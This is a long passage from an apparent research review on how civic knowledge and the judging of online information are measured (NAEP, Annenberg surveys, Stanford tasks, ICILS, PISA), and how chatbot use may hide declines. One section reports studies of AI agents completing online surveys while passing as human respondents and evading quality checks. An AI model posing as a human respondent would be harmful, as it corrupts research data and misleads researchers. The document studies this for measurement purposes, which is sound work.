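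NAEP has ways to check how hard students try. The *2006 Grade 8 Sample Questions Booklet* asks students how hard they tried compared with other tests and how important it was to them to do well. NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2026* (2025) also lists questions on effort, as well as plans to record how long students spend on tasks. A student who answers a long question in three seconds probably hasn't read it. If NCES published the share of such fast answers for each round, readers could tell a fall in effort from a fall in knowledge much better than they can from scores.

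Effort will matter even more from 2026 on if students who are used to AI give up sooner without it, as the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues tentatively suggested.

### The 2026 round

Testing ran from January 26 to March 20, 2026 (Soldner and Muldoon, *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card*, 2026). NAGB's *Assessment Schedule* (2026) lists the civics results for release in summer 2027. Most of the eighth-graders tested were in fifth grade when ChatGPT came out, so they have had access to chatbots throughout middle school.

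In 2022 students took the test on tablets that NCES brought to the school and connected to its own closed network. In 2026 most schools could use their own devices and internet connection, with the test running in an NCES application. On Chromebooks the application runs in kiosk mode, which keeps students out of other programs. The scores should still mostly reflect unaided work, but that now depends more on software and supervision.

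The change of device could also shift scores. To allow an estimate of this effect, NCES assigned some schools that could have used their own devices to use NAEP's instead, so that they could be compared with similar schools that used their own. Testers call this a bridge study. Comparing all schools that used their own devices with all those that didn't would be misleading, because schools with good equipment differ in other ways.

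The Nation's Report Card's *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Science at Grade 8* describes how NCES split students within the same school between two types of device for an earlier science test. Assigning whole schools instead is noisier for the same number of students. If the 2026 average has the same standard error as the 2022 average, the minimum detectable change is 2.4 points without any error from the bridge. An extra point of error from the bridge would raise it to 3.7 points and reduce the chance of detecting a true fall of 1.4 points from 36% to 18%.

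The 2026 round can serve as a first reading from the period of wide AI use, because it follows the same framework as every round since 1998 and the 2022 round gives a baseline from just before chatbots arrived. But comparing the two rounds can't show how AI affected scores. The students tested in 2026 were in second grade when schools closed for the pandemic, while those tested in 2022 were in sixth, so the two groups missed different lessons. NCES's *2026 Student Questionnaires* (2025) also drops the general questions about recovery from the pandemic, which would have helped to separate out the pandemic's effects.

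Results in other subjects give some idea of what to expect. NAGB's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (June 2026) reported no change in reading or maths scores for 13-year-olds. A flat civics score would therefore fit a general lack of recovery. A drop of 4 or 5 points would be hard to attribute to chance or devices, and would be a reason to investigate AI seriously, alongside other possible causes.

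### State results and a new framework

NCES will test eighth-graders in civics again in 2028, and states will be able to opt in to their own results for the first time. Differences between states could in principle help identify the effect of AI, as differences between countries could in ICCS. But no state has a civics result from before chatbots, and the second round of state results won't come until 2032, when the test is due to change.

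The current framework dates from 1996 (Sparks, *NAEP Civics Tests Could Expand to Offer State-by-State Results*, 2026). EdTrust (2026), an education advocacy group, argues that the framework misses how people now get political information and how misinformation has affected civics education. NAGB plans to finish a new framework by August 2027 for use from 2032, and is discussing media literacy among other subjects.

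NCES could maintain the trend under a new framework by keeping enough old questions, or by giving the old and new tests to equivalent groups of students in the same year and measuring the difference. According to NAGB's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026), the board wants to maintain the trend where possible. Either method would add linking error, and neither would provide earlier results for new content. If the 2032 test includes questions about judging information online, their trend will begin ten years after ChatGPT's release. The old questions are therefore worth keeping, even if they feel dated.

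The twelfth-grade average fell from 151 in 2006 to 148 in 2010, so 2022 may not have been the first real fall in NAEP civics at any grade. Twelfth-graders last took the test in 2010 and will take it again in 2032. The 2010 test was on paper, and according to the board summary, a trend may not be feasible for grades 4 and 12. NAEP will therefore probably have no usable civics baseline from before AI for American students nearing voting age.

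## Surveys of what adults know about politics

Evidence on adults' civic knowledge comes from surveys that include a few factual questions about politics. Some of these questions date back to the 1940s, and one American survey repeats its questions every year, so adult surveys can show when a change began more precisely than school tests can. But they are much worse at preventing respondents from getting help, because many people now answer alone at home on a device they can also use to look up the answers.

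### Offices, rules and parties

The political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter define political knowledge as "the range of factual information about politics that is stored in ...", a definition that Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) use. A fact that someone looks up during the survey therefore doesn't count. In *Measuring Political Knowledge*, Delli Carpini and Keeter pointed out that political scientists had no generally accepted measure of political knowledge, and they put together a short battery of questions from election surveys.

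The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters, asks what job or political office various people hold. DeBell, in *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, asked about Mike Pence, Nancy Pelosi, Angela Merkel and John Roberts. Respondents answered in their own words, and a computer script gave credit for any answer containing the right key text, so "veep" counted for Pence. Other common questions ask how long a senator's term is or where the two main parties fall on a scale from liberal to conservative. The score is usually the number of correct answers. Sets of questions this short aren't very reliable, so they tend to understate a real decline in knowledge.

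Barabas and colleagues separate static facts from surveillance facts, and general facts from facts about particular policies, such as whether unemployment has risen. The length of a senator's term is a static fact, so someone can learn it at school and remember it for life. Who the Speaker of the House is counts as a surveillance fact, because people have to keep up with the news to know it. Questions about static facts are better for measuring trends, because a question about the vice president gets easier or harder depending on how famous the current one is.

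### The trend since the 1940s

*Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics* (Delli Carpini, 1991) reports a 1989 telephone survey that asked 610 American adults 14 questions the polling company Gallup had asked between 1945 and 1957. The share of people answering correctly rose on eight questions, changed by one percentage point on three, and fell by 5, 9 and 10 points on the other three. With a sample of 610, a change on one question has to be nearly 6 points to be detectable, even counting only the sampling error in the 1989 survey, so several of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

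Americans had far more schooling in 1989 than in the 1940s, which one would expect to raise their scores. Once Delli Carpini took education into account, knowledge appeared to have declined on most of the questions. The national civics test showed the reverse pattern, with every large group of students gaining while the average stayed flat. The decline within education levels doesn't necessarily mean that schools got worse. In the 1940s most adults, including many capable people, had never finished high school. By 1989 the adults without a diploma were a smaller and more disadvantaged group, so their average could fall without any individual knowing less.

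The best-known yearly figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asks American adults to name the three branches of government.

| Year | Survey method | Named all three branches |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Phone | about 25% |
| 2018 | Phone | 32% |
| 2019 | Phone | 39% |
| 2021 | Phone | 56% |
| 2022 | Phone | 47% |
| 2023 | Online | 66% |
| 2024 | Online | 65% |
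| 2025 | Online | 70% |
| 2026 | Online | 65% |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans' Knowledge of the Branches of Government Is Declining* reported the 2016 low. By 2021 the share had more than doubled. Education Week (2019) reported a slower rise in correct answers to another of the survey's questions, whether a 5–4 Supreme Court ruling is binding, from 45% in 2007 to 59% in 2019.

Knowledge of the branches of government seems to rise and fall with the news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans' Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022) connects the high scores of 2020 and 2021 with two years of impeachments, a pandemic and a contested election. The center's *Americans' Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2025) links the rises in 2018 and 2025 to the many executive actions and court cases under President Trump.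 If people learn the names of the branches from a year of headlines and soon forget them, the question measures attention to current events as much as lasting capacity.

Some of the swings are too large to be changes in knowledge. Between 2021 and 2022, the share who named freedom of religion as a First Amendment right fell from 56% to 24%, and the share who named freedom of the press fell from 50% to 20%. The share who named freedom of speech, which is probably the first right most people think of, fell by only 11 points. The average number of rights each person named dropped from 2.3 to 1.3. The same pattern would appear if respondents had become quicker to stop after their first answer, or if interviewers had pressed them less for a second.

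The jump from 47% to 66% in 2023 coincided with a switch from phone to online surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran the survey both ways in 2022 and found that online respondents generally scored higher, so it doesn't treat the earlier and later figures as one trend (*Many Don't Know Key Facts About U.S. Constitution, Annenberg Civics Study Finds*, 2023). The center's *Mode Effects in Online Knowledge Surveys* (2023) covers five surveys that guided the switch, including attempts to discourage people from searching for answers. The switch was probably unavoidable, since very few people now agree to phone surveys. But the regular online series began in August 2023, more than eight months after ChatGPT's release, so it has almost no baseline from before chatbots.

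*A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026) provides the latest figures. In August 2026, 65% of 1,034 adults named all three branches, not significantly different from 70% the year before. The share who named freedom of speech as a First Amendment right fell significantly, from 79% to 73%. Only 9% named all five First Amendment rights, and 24% named none.

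The share of people who could name the branches of government rose five points between 2024 and 2025, a statistically significant change. The five-point fall a year later was not significant, probably because the 2026 sample was smaller than the 2025 sample of 1,684 people. Assuming weighting reduces the precision of both surveys by the same proportion, the minimum detectable change between 2025 and 2026 is nearly 8 points. In the running example of heavy AI use, where average skill falls by 0.04 standard deviations, the share who could name the branches would fall by about 1.5 points. The survey would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting that fall, even though it runs every year.

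### Guessing and "don't know"

Suppose that a share k of people know an answer and everyone else guesses at random among m choices. The share who answer correctly is

k + (1 − k)/m

Guessing on multiple-choice questions makes people look better informed than they are and makes a decline in knowledge harder to see. If people who don't know the answer guess at random, a 10-point fall in knowledge lowers the score by 7.5 points when there are four choices and by only 5 when there are two.

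Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered a "don't know" option and about half of the questions had only two choices. They also give an example from earlier research in which a survey discouraged "don't know" answers and 60.7% of answers were correct, but 47.1% after a correction for guessing.

Their own experiment studied partisan gaps, the tendency of Democrats and Republicans to do better on questions whose answers suit their side. In 2017 they randomly assigned 1,253 online workers to four versions of a quiz on nine disputed facts, such as where Barack Obama was born and whether the planet is warming. The first version imitated a typical commercial poll. It had no "don't know" option, told people what some others believed, added background information and did nothing to discourage guessing. People were 35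 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their party.

Removing the line about other people's beliefs made no real difference to the gap, which was 38 points. When the researchers also added a "don't know" option and a preamble asking people not to guess or look anything up, the gap fell to 21 points, about 40% below the first version. It was 22 points when they removed the background information as well. Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the usual gap comes from people who don't know the answer and pick one that makes their party look good. Counting only confident answers shrank the gap by another half.

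The overall share of correct answers was also 6 to 8 percentage points lower in the two versions that discouraged guessing. A pollster who added a "don't know" option between two rounds could therefore create an apparent decline several times larger than the one in the running example.

Researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Its supporters have evidence that people who choose it have very little knowledge that the survey misses. Critics reply that the survey misses a good deal, and that cautious people choose "don't know" when bolder people with the same partial memory would guess, often correctly. For measuring trends, keeping the same format matters more than choosing the best one. Even a fixed format can mislead if people's willingness to guess changes, as it might if they got used to having a confident answer to every question.

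### Do these facts matter for political judgment?

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directed the Annenberg survey, argues that people will struggle to hold leaders accountable if they don't understand what each branch of government can do and how the others keep it in check. Studies of voters give her some support. According to DeBell, studies have repeatedly found that people's policy preferences predict their vote better when they know more about politics. *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys* (Clifford and Jerit 2016) found that people with higher knowledge scores listed more considerations when they explained their views on gun control and health care. Both findings are correlations, and an interest in politics could lead people both to learn more facts and to have more reasons for their views.

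The main objection is that voters can make good choices without such facts by relying on party labels, endorsements or friends who follow politics. Someone who can't name the judicial branch may still understand that a court can block a president's order. The 2022 Annenberg survey gives only weak evidence of this. In it, 47% named the three branches and 73% said that a president can't ignore a Supreme Court ruling he thinks is wrong, but the second question had only two substantive answers, and 22% chose the wrong one. If as many people guessed right as guessed wrong, only about 51% knew the answer.

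Another objection is that surveys catch people unprepared and give them no reason to think hard. DeBell describes an experiment by the political scientists Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia, who paid some online respondents a dollar for each correct answer and gave them a minute per question. These respondents answered more questions correctly than an unpaid group. The money may have made them try harder to remember, but DeBell points out that it may also have led them to look up answers online.

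The objections are strong enough that a knowledge score shouldn't be used as a measure of judgment. Reliance on AI could also weaken any link between knowing facts and judging well. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news every day may well learn more facts while weighing fewer arguments, so their judgment could decline even if their score held steady.

### How often people look up the answers

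Researchers have three main ways to find out who looked up an answer. They can ask people afterwards. They can include a catch question, such as the year of the Supreme Court case Geer v. Connecticut, which is so obscure that anyone who gets it right almost certainly looked it up. Or they can record which websites people visit during the survey, as Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) did in *Who's cheating on your survey?* with people who had agreed to be tracked.

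The kind of sample matters too. Opt-in panels consist of people who sign up to take surveys, usually for rewards, while probability panels consist of people the survey organization chose at random and invited. Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is a marketplace for small paid online tasks, including surveys.

| Sample | How researchers detected lookups | Share who looked up answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
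| MTurk workers, 2014–15 | Asked afterwards | 4–7% | Clifford and Jerit |
| YouGov opt-in panel, 2015 | Asked afterwards | 14% | Clifford and Jerit |
| US university students, 2014–15 | Asked afterwards | 24–41% | Clifford and Jerit |
| US opt-in panels, 2019–20 | Catch questions | 17–29% | DeBell |
| US probability panel, 2020, after a request not to | Catch question | 3% | DeBell |
| German opt-in panel, 2017 | Web tracking | 23% at least once in four rounds | Munzert and colleagues |
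| US opt-in panel, 2018–19, after a pledge not to | Web tracking | Under 1% | Munzert and colleagues |

Clifford and Jerit suggest that MTurk workers rarely look up answers because they lose money by spending time on it. Students in politics courses have more time and more reason to seem knowledgeable, even to themselves.

The self-reported figures are probably too low. In one of DeBell's surveys, a quarter of the people who had looked up a catch question denied it. Among those who looked it up after the survey asked them not to, 44% didn't admit it. Munzert and colleagues caught four people searching in the American panel, and none of them admitted it.

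The lookup rate for a single question is much lower than the rate for a whole survey. In the German panel, the rate ranged from 0 to 12% across questions. It averaged 8% when people had to name parties' leading candidates in their own words, and 1% when they had to pick real news events from a list. People most often looked up which body elects the chancellor. They were more likely to search if they knew less about politics, had more education, or had more confidence in their political abilities.

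Tracking misses some searches, such as those on an unregistered phone, but the cheaper alternatives are worse. Visits to other websites were a poor sign that someone was looking up answers. Two-thirds of the German respondents made such visits during at least one survey, but only about a third of those people were looking up answers, while the rest were reading email, shopping or watching videos. Response times didn't identify searchers well either. A statistical model that used them found 60% of the lookups, but 40% of the answers it flagged had not been looked up.

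Survey method greatly affects scores. In the 2016 ANES, 23% of people interviewed in person knew that a senator's term is six years, compared with 45% of those who answered online. Some of that gap may come from differences in who agreed to take part. *Data Collection Mode Effects On Political Knowledge* found significant differences between survey methods on 10 of 13 knowledge questions, with web respondents generally the most accurate. An election study that moved from interviews to the web could therefore record a large rise in knowledge even if people knew no more than before.

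### Asking people not to search

Firmly asking respondents not to look up answers works fairly well. DeBell told some respondents that a few questions were so hard that a correct answer would suggest they had looked it up, and asked them to guess. This cut lookups on one catch question from 24% to 7%. Also asking people to promise made no clear difference on its own, although at least 95% promised. Lookups fell to 3% when the survey combined the request, the promise and a reminder for anyone caught on an earlier catch question.

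Clifford and Jerit are more favourable to promises not to look up answers. Among students, a promise cut self-reported lookups from 41% to under 10%, and the average score fell from 5.1 to 4.4 out of 8. The drop in scores suggests that the promise did change behaviour, but self-reports probably exaggerate the effect because someone who has just broken a promise has an extra reason to lie. A 30-second limit on each question also reduced lookups. However, students who admitted looking things up typically took only 27 seconds per question, so a limit short enough to stop them might also cut off honest people who think slowly.

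DeBell found that showing a photograph of a politician instead of the name also worked. At most 1.6% of people answered a catch question in this form. He collected those results in 2019 and 2020, when searching by image was cumbersome, so the protection may have weakened since.

The evidence is mixed on how much looking up answers damages a survey. Clifford and Jerit gave students one set of political questions in a lab and another online, and the online scores were less closely related to how much attention the students paid to politics. In their YouGov sample, knowledge was a somewhat better predictor of how many considerations people listed when they had promised not to look up answers, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Munzert and colleagues corrected their German scores for every lookup they found and saw no meaningful change in which kinds of people seemed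 knowledgeable.

These results are compatible, since a lookup rate of a few percent per question will hardly change a correlation, while a rate of 40% might well do so. But Munzert and colleagues were studying who knows more than whom. Tracking whether a whole population is losing knowledge requires the average, which a few extra lookups can shift by as much as a real decline would.

### How lookups can hide a decline

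The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people answer 60% of questions correctly on their own and 90% when they look up the answers. If a share r of answers come from lookups, the observed score is

observed = (1 − r) × unaided + r × assisted

With lookups at 5%, the observed score is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 90 = 61.5. Some years later, the unaided score has fallen to 54 and lookups have risen to 30%. The observed score is now 0.70 × 54 + 0.30 × 90 = 64.8, which is 3.3 points higher even though people know less.

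Lookups only have to pass about 21%, rather than 30%, for the observed score to rise above its starting point and hide the whole six-point loss. A rise in lookups from 5% to 10% would be enough to hide a smaller loss, such as the 1.5 points in the running example. The example also assumes that people who look things up know as much as everyone else. If they know less, as in the German panel, lookups raise the average even more.

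Researchers who know the lookup rate can reverse the calculation:

unaided = (observed − r × assisted) / (1 − r)

With r at 30%, this correctly gives 54. If researchers believe r is 20%, they get 58.5 and miss three-quarters of the decline. Keeping lookups low from the start is safer. If r were 3% in both years, the observed scores would be 60.9 and 55.1, which would show nearly all of the decline.

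Chatbots are likely to raise the rate, because they make it easy to get a direct answer to almost any question. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Those figures include use for any purpose, and the available measurements of chatbot use in surveys mostly concern questions that people answer in their own words. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, in which 34% of people said they had used AI for such questions.

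*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Pew researchers read the written answers of 11,114 people in an opt-in survey from November 2024 and judged that 1% were probably AI-generated. The true figure may be higher, because they could catch only answers in a recognizable AI style. Neither figure measures how often people ask a chatbot for facts such as the length of a senator's term, and checking for AI style cannot detect this when the question is multiple-choice.

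### Automated respondents

Some respondents may be AI systems. Westwood showed that an AI system can complete whole surveys with coherent answers and pass nearly all the usual quality checks. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a sensible response came from a human, and that they should reconsider relying on surveys anyone can join.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that AI poses problems but think Westwood overstates them. They say he conflates three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that stay in a commercial panel for months without human involvement. They say he demonstrated only the second. To remain in a managed panel, an agent would also need a believable account history and have to pass checks on devices and on patterns across many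 surveys. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Researchers at Prolific and several universities have since looked for automated respondents directly, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes. They flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Most of the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots the researchers tried for comparison outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The flagged responses therefore probably came from older, scripted bots rather than AI chatbots.

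This is reasonable evidence that AI agents weren't common in those panels, but Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. In trials, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by humans. Its true false alarm rate could still be up to about 2%, so the responses flagged outside MTurk could all have come from humans. The tool could also miss AI systems unlike the five it was tried on.

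Whether 1% or 16% of survey respondents are automated makes a considerable difference to the average knowledge score. If automated respondents answered 90% of the questions correctly and humans 60%, the average would rise by 0.3 percentage points in a sample that was 1% automated and by 4.8 points in one that was 16% automated.

Probability panels are much less exposed to this problem. Mercer calls them generally immune to bogus respondents, because nobody can join one by signing up for rewards. Opt-in surveys already had serious trouble with bogus respondents before AI agents arrived. In the 2024 survey, 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

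However, random recruitment can't stop a genuine panel member from looking up answers with a chatbot. The 3% lookup rate in DeBell's probability panel is encouraging, but it dates from 2020. Repeating his catch questions in the same panel would be a cheap way to find out whether the rate has risen.

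## Tests of how people judge online information

Tests of how people judge online information show them a website, post or video and ask whether it is trustworthy. They often measure how well people look things up, which would invalidate the results of a knowledge survey. Judging sources is closer to what citizens do when they follow politics than naming the branches of government is. The tests also go further than the ICCS question about how fake news could harm a democracy, which students can answer without being able to recognize fake news. But most of these tests are recent, and they are hard to repeat because the internet changes so quickly.

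### A photograph of daisies

The best-known tasks come from a research group at Stanford University, which calls the skill "civic online reasoning". The Stanford History Education Group's *Evaluating Information* (2016) prints several of them in full. In one, high school students see a post from the photo-sharing site Imgur with a picture of misshapen daisies. The caption blames "nuclear birth defects", and the title links the flowers to Fukushima, the site of Japan's 2011 nuclear disaster. Students write whether the post is strong evidence about conditions near the power plant, and explain why. A scorer then places each answer at one of three levels:

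| Level | What the student argues |
|---|---|
| Beginning | The post is strong evidence, or the reasoning is wrong or incoherent |
| Emerging | The post isn't strong evidence, but the student doesn't ask who posted it or where the photo came from |
| Mastery | The post isn't strong evidence, because nobody knows who posted it or where the photo was taken |

Of the 170 students who took the final version, fewer than 20% reached Mastery, and nearly 40% called the post strong evidence. Another quarter rejected it only because it showed flowers and no other plants or animals. These students would have answered a yes-or-no question correctly, although they had apparently taken the photo at face value.

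The group's later national study, *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021), gave six tasks to 3,446 high school students who had a live internet connection and matched the demographic profile of American high schoolers. The testing took place between June 2018 and May 2019, according to the Stanford History Education Group's summary of the study, also titled *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*. The students came from 16 districts in 14 states, according to the News Literacy Project's *Study*.

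The hardest task was about a climate change website run by a group with fossil fuel funding. Some 96% of students never learned of those ties, and fewer than 2% of answers reached Mastery. Two-thirds couldn't tell news stories from ads on the home page of the magazine Slate, even though the ads were labeled "sponsored content". 52% accepted an anonymous Facebook video as strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. A quick search would have shown that the video came from Russia, but only three students found the source. Overall, 90% of students got no credit on four of the six tasks.

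Results this low make the test poor at detecting a decline, because few students have scores that could fall. In the running example of heavy AI use, the pass rate on a task that half of students pass would drop by about 1.6 percentage points, and two rounds of 3,446 students would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting the drop. On a task that 4% pass, the rate would drop by a third of a point, and the chance of detecting it would be about one in ten. Both chances would be lower if the calculation accounted for the clustering of students in 16 districts.

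The two studies can't establish a trend, although the News Literacy Project describes the national results as little changed since 2016. The 2016 students came from schools in the group's teacher networks and weren't a national sample. The students' ages also differed, even on a similar task. In 2016, more than 80% of middle school students took the Slate ad for a news story, while the two-thirds who made a similar mistake in the national study were in high school.

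### Lateral reading

The climate website looks respectable, so students who stay on it will find little reason to distrust it. Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar site almost at once, open new tabs and search for what other people say about the organization behind it. Researchers call this lateral reading. *Measuring what matters* reports that academics and college students given the same problems as the fact-checkers often reached the wrong conclusion because they judged sites by how they looked.

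Students can learn lateral reading quickly. *Measuring what matters* followed ninth-graders whose biology teacher gave five hour-long lessons on it over the 2021–22 school year. The number of answers that showed an attempt to investigate who was behind a climate website rose from 8 of 109 (7%) before the lessons to 67 (61%) afterwards. Some of those students still got the answer wrong, for instance because they found that Exxon Mobil had funded the organization and took this as a sign that it was credible. The study had no control group, and the teacher had helped to design the lessons, so the gain is probably larger than a typical school could expect.

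Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources. The average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. Lateral reading produced the largest gains, and lessons that used the open internet worked better than those that didn't. But the results varied widely. Fendt and colleagues expect the effect in a new study to fall between −0.33 and 1.17, which implies that about one in seven programmes would leave students worse at assessing sources than if they had not been taught.

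Gains from short lessons may not last. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that, in a study of 459 Swedish upper secondary students, such lessons had no long-term effect on their ability to tell credible news from misleading news.

A few hours of teaching seem too little to create a new ability, and ninth-graders presumably already know how to open a tab and search for a name. Most of them probably lack the habit of doing so. The tasks therefore measure willingness as well as skill, and a score could fall because people had stopped bothering to check, which would be nearly as bad for self-government as a loss of skill. Researchers therefore have to observe what people do rather than rely on what they report. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, students said before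 the course that they used such strategies between "sometimes" and "often", but it would be surprising if they used them that frequently.

### Rating headlines

Much of the research on misinformation uses a quicker method. In the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, for example, people see 20 headlines, half of them real and half invented, and judge which are real. This has serious advantages for tracking a large population, because the test takes a few minutes, needs no scorers, and collects 20 answers from each person, while a Stanford task collects one.

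*Measuring what matters* argues that tests asking people to judge a headline without letting them investigate it fail to measure the skill that matters, which is investigating. One earlier study had people rate an invented tweet that read "Worldwide rise of left-wing extremist groups damaging world economy: UN report", and treated distrust as the right response. But the respected magazine Foreign Policy has published an article headlined "Far-right extremism is a global problem". Someone who had learned to reject alarming headlines on sight would reject that one too, unless they looked up the magazine.

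The objection is fair, but first impressions also matter because people scroll past most headlines without checking them. A headline test measures those impressions, provided nobody looks the headlines up. People who take the test at home can do so, just as they can look up answers to an online knowledge quiz.

### Discernment and distrust

A person can score well on false headlines by believing nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to accept or reject. It needs two numbers: the share of true headlines a person accepts (H) and the share of false headlines they accept (F). Then

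discernment = z(H) − z(F)

distrust = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts true and false headlines equally often has a discernment of zero, however suspicious they are.

Suppose a country runs the same test in two different years. The first row below shows the results from the first year, and the other two show possible results from the second.

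| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Discernment | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Second year, people more distrustful | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Second year, people more distrustful and less discerning | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

In both versions of the second year, people believe fewer false headlines. A researcher who measured only belief in false headlines would report progress, although discernment hasn't changed in one version and has fallen by more than a quarter in the other. This could easily happen in practice, because years of warnings about fake news and AI-generated video may well make people more suspicious of everything, including accurate reporting.

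Discernment can also rise in more than one way. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. Some learned to investigate news outlets by lateral reading, and others learned to search for evidence on a particular claim. Both groups became slightly more discerning, though some effects were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for evidence increased trust in trustworthy ones.

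Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer distinguishable from the untrained control group, partly because everyone had improved. If people improved because they had already taken the test, scores could rise in a panel that repeats the same test with the same people, even while the population was getting worse at judging online information.

### The one test with a trend

IEA, which runs the ICCS civics test, also runs the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS). ICILS tested eighth-graders in 2013, 2018 and 2023. It is the only test discussed here with comparable national results from more than one date. Its scale works like the ICCS scale. The 2023 test reused 64 questions that IEA had kept secret after earlier rounds.

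Fraillon (2024), in *An International Perspective on Digital Literacy*, reports results for seven countries with comparable samples in 2013 and 2023.

| Country | 2013 | 2023 | Change | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 537 | 502 | −35 | 17 |
| Czech Republic | 553 | 525 | −28 | 16 |
| Slovenia | 511 | 483 | −27 | 16 |
| Croatia | 512 | 487 | −26 | 19 |
| Germany | 523 | 502 | −22 | 18 |
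| Slovakia | 517 | 499 | −19 | 20 |
| South Korea | 536 | 540 | +4 | 17 |

Differences of a point are due to rounding. The six falls are statistically significant. The average change is −22 points, and the standard errors imply that all seven countries share a linking error of about 4.8 points. With sampling error included, the 95% confidence interval for the average fall is roughly 12 to 32 points, so chance in the choice of repeated questions can't explain the fall.

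Between 2018 and 2023, scores fell significantly in Denmark (by 35 points), Finland (24) and Germany (16), rose by 12 in Luxembourg, and didn't change significantly in France, Kazakhstan, Portugal, South Korea or Uruguay. Italy's score rose by 30, but its students took the 2018 test earlier in the school year. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US education department, reports a fall from 519 to 482 in the United States, where participation in 2023 was below IEA's standard.

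Chatbots are an unlikely cause, since students took the 2023 test within about a year of ChatGPT's release. The pandemic is more plausible, and so is a shift from computers to phones, because ICILS covers much more than judging sources. It defines computer and information literacy as the ability to use computers to "investigate, create, and communicate". In one published module, students gather information about breathing and turn it into a presentation for younger children. A student who grew up with a phone could lose points on the presentation software but be as good as earlier students at spotting an unreliable website. The falling scores are a reason to worry about digital skills in general, but only weak evidence that young people have become worse at judging information.

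Between the 2018 and 2023 rounds of ICILS, the smallest detectable change for a single country ranged from 10 to 19 points. If the next round is equally precise, a 4-point loss, as in the running example, will usually go undetected. ICILS also runs only every five years.

That round, due in 2028, will test how students deal with AI. Fraillon (2025) writes in *ICILS 2028* that students will have to write and revise prompts and evaluate whether AI output is relevant, true and accurate. He says these questions will go into both the literacy test and a separate test of computational thinking. A European Commission official, interviewed in IEA Insider (2025), places them in the computational thinking test, which all countries will now have to take. Literacy scores will be easier to compare with those from 2013 if the AI questions stay out of the literacy test; otherwise, IEA will have to check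 that the questions fit the existing scale.

### A simulated internet

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, plans a test closer to the Stanford tasks. Its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in its 2029 round. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) describes a first draft of the design. In its example task, students receive a message in a simulated chat tool asking them to analyse a news page. They can open a new tab, type in search terms, choose among the results and compare several pages before replying. Because the test can record these steps, it could show directly whether students read laterally. In shorter tasks, students pick out ads and AI-generated images and justify their choices.

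Every student who takes PISA's 2029 test of media and AI literacy will see the same simulated pages, which a live internet connection can't guarantee. But the test has no earlier round to compare with. PISA adds a special subject to each round and changes it every time. The 2025 subject was learning in the digital world, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA)*. Unless the OECD makes an exception or an individual country reuses the questions, the only results for media and AI literacy will be from 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release.

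### Why these tests age

A question about a social media post may be out of date in five years, much sooner than one about the length of a senator's term, which can stay the same for 50. In a 2016 Stanford task, students had to recognize the blue checkmark that distinguished a verified Facebook account from a fake one. Facebook's owner has since begun selling checkmarks to ordinary users, so the mark now means something different. Tasks that use the live internet can also change even when their wording doesn't. The study made the voter fraud video well known, so a student who searches for it today may find an article about the test.

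Search engines have changed the tasks more deeply because many now put an AI-written overview above the results, as Fraillon points out. Suppose that 10% of students search for the organization behind a website and half of those find out who funds it, for a score of 5%. If an AI overview then names the funder in its first line and 90% of those who search notice it, the score rises to 9%, although no more students think to check and none has had to compare sources. Researchers could block the overviews, but then they would be testing people on a kind of search page that many no longer use. Allowing or banning such tools affects every instrument, and here it determines which skill the test measures.

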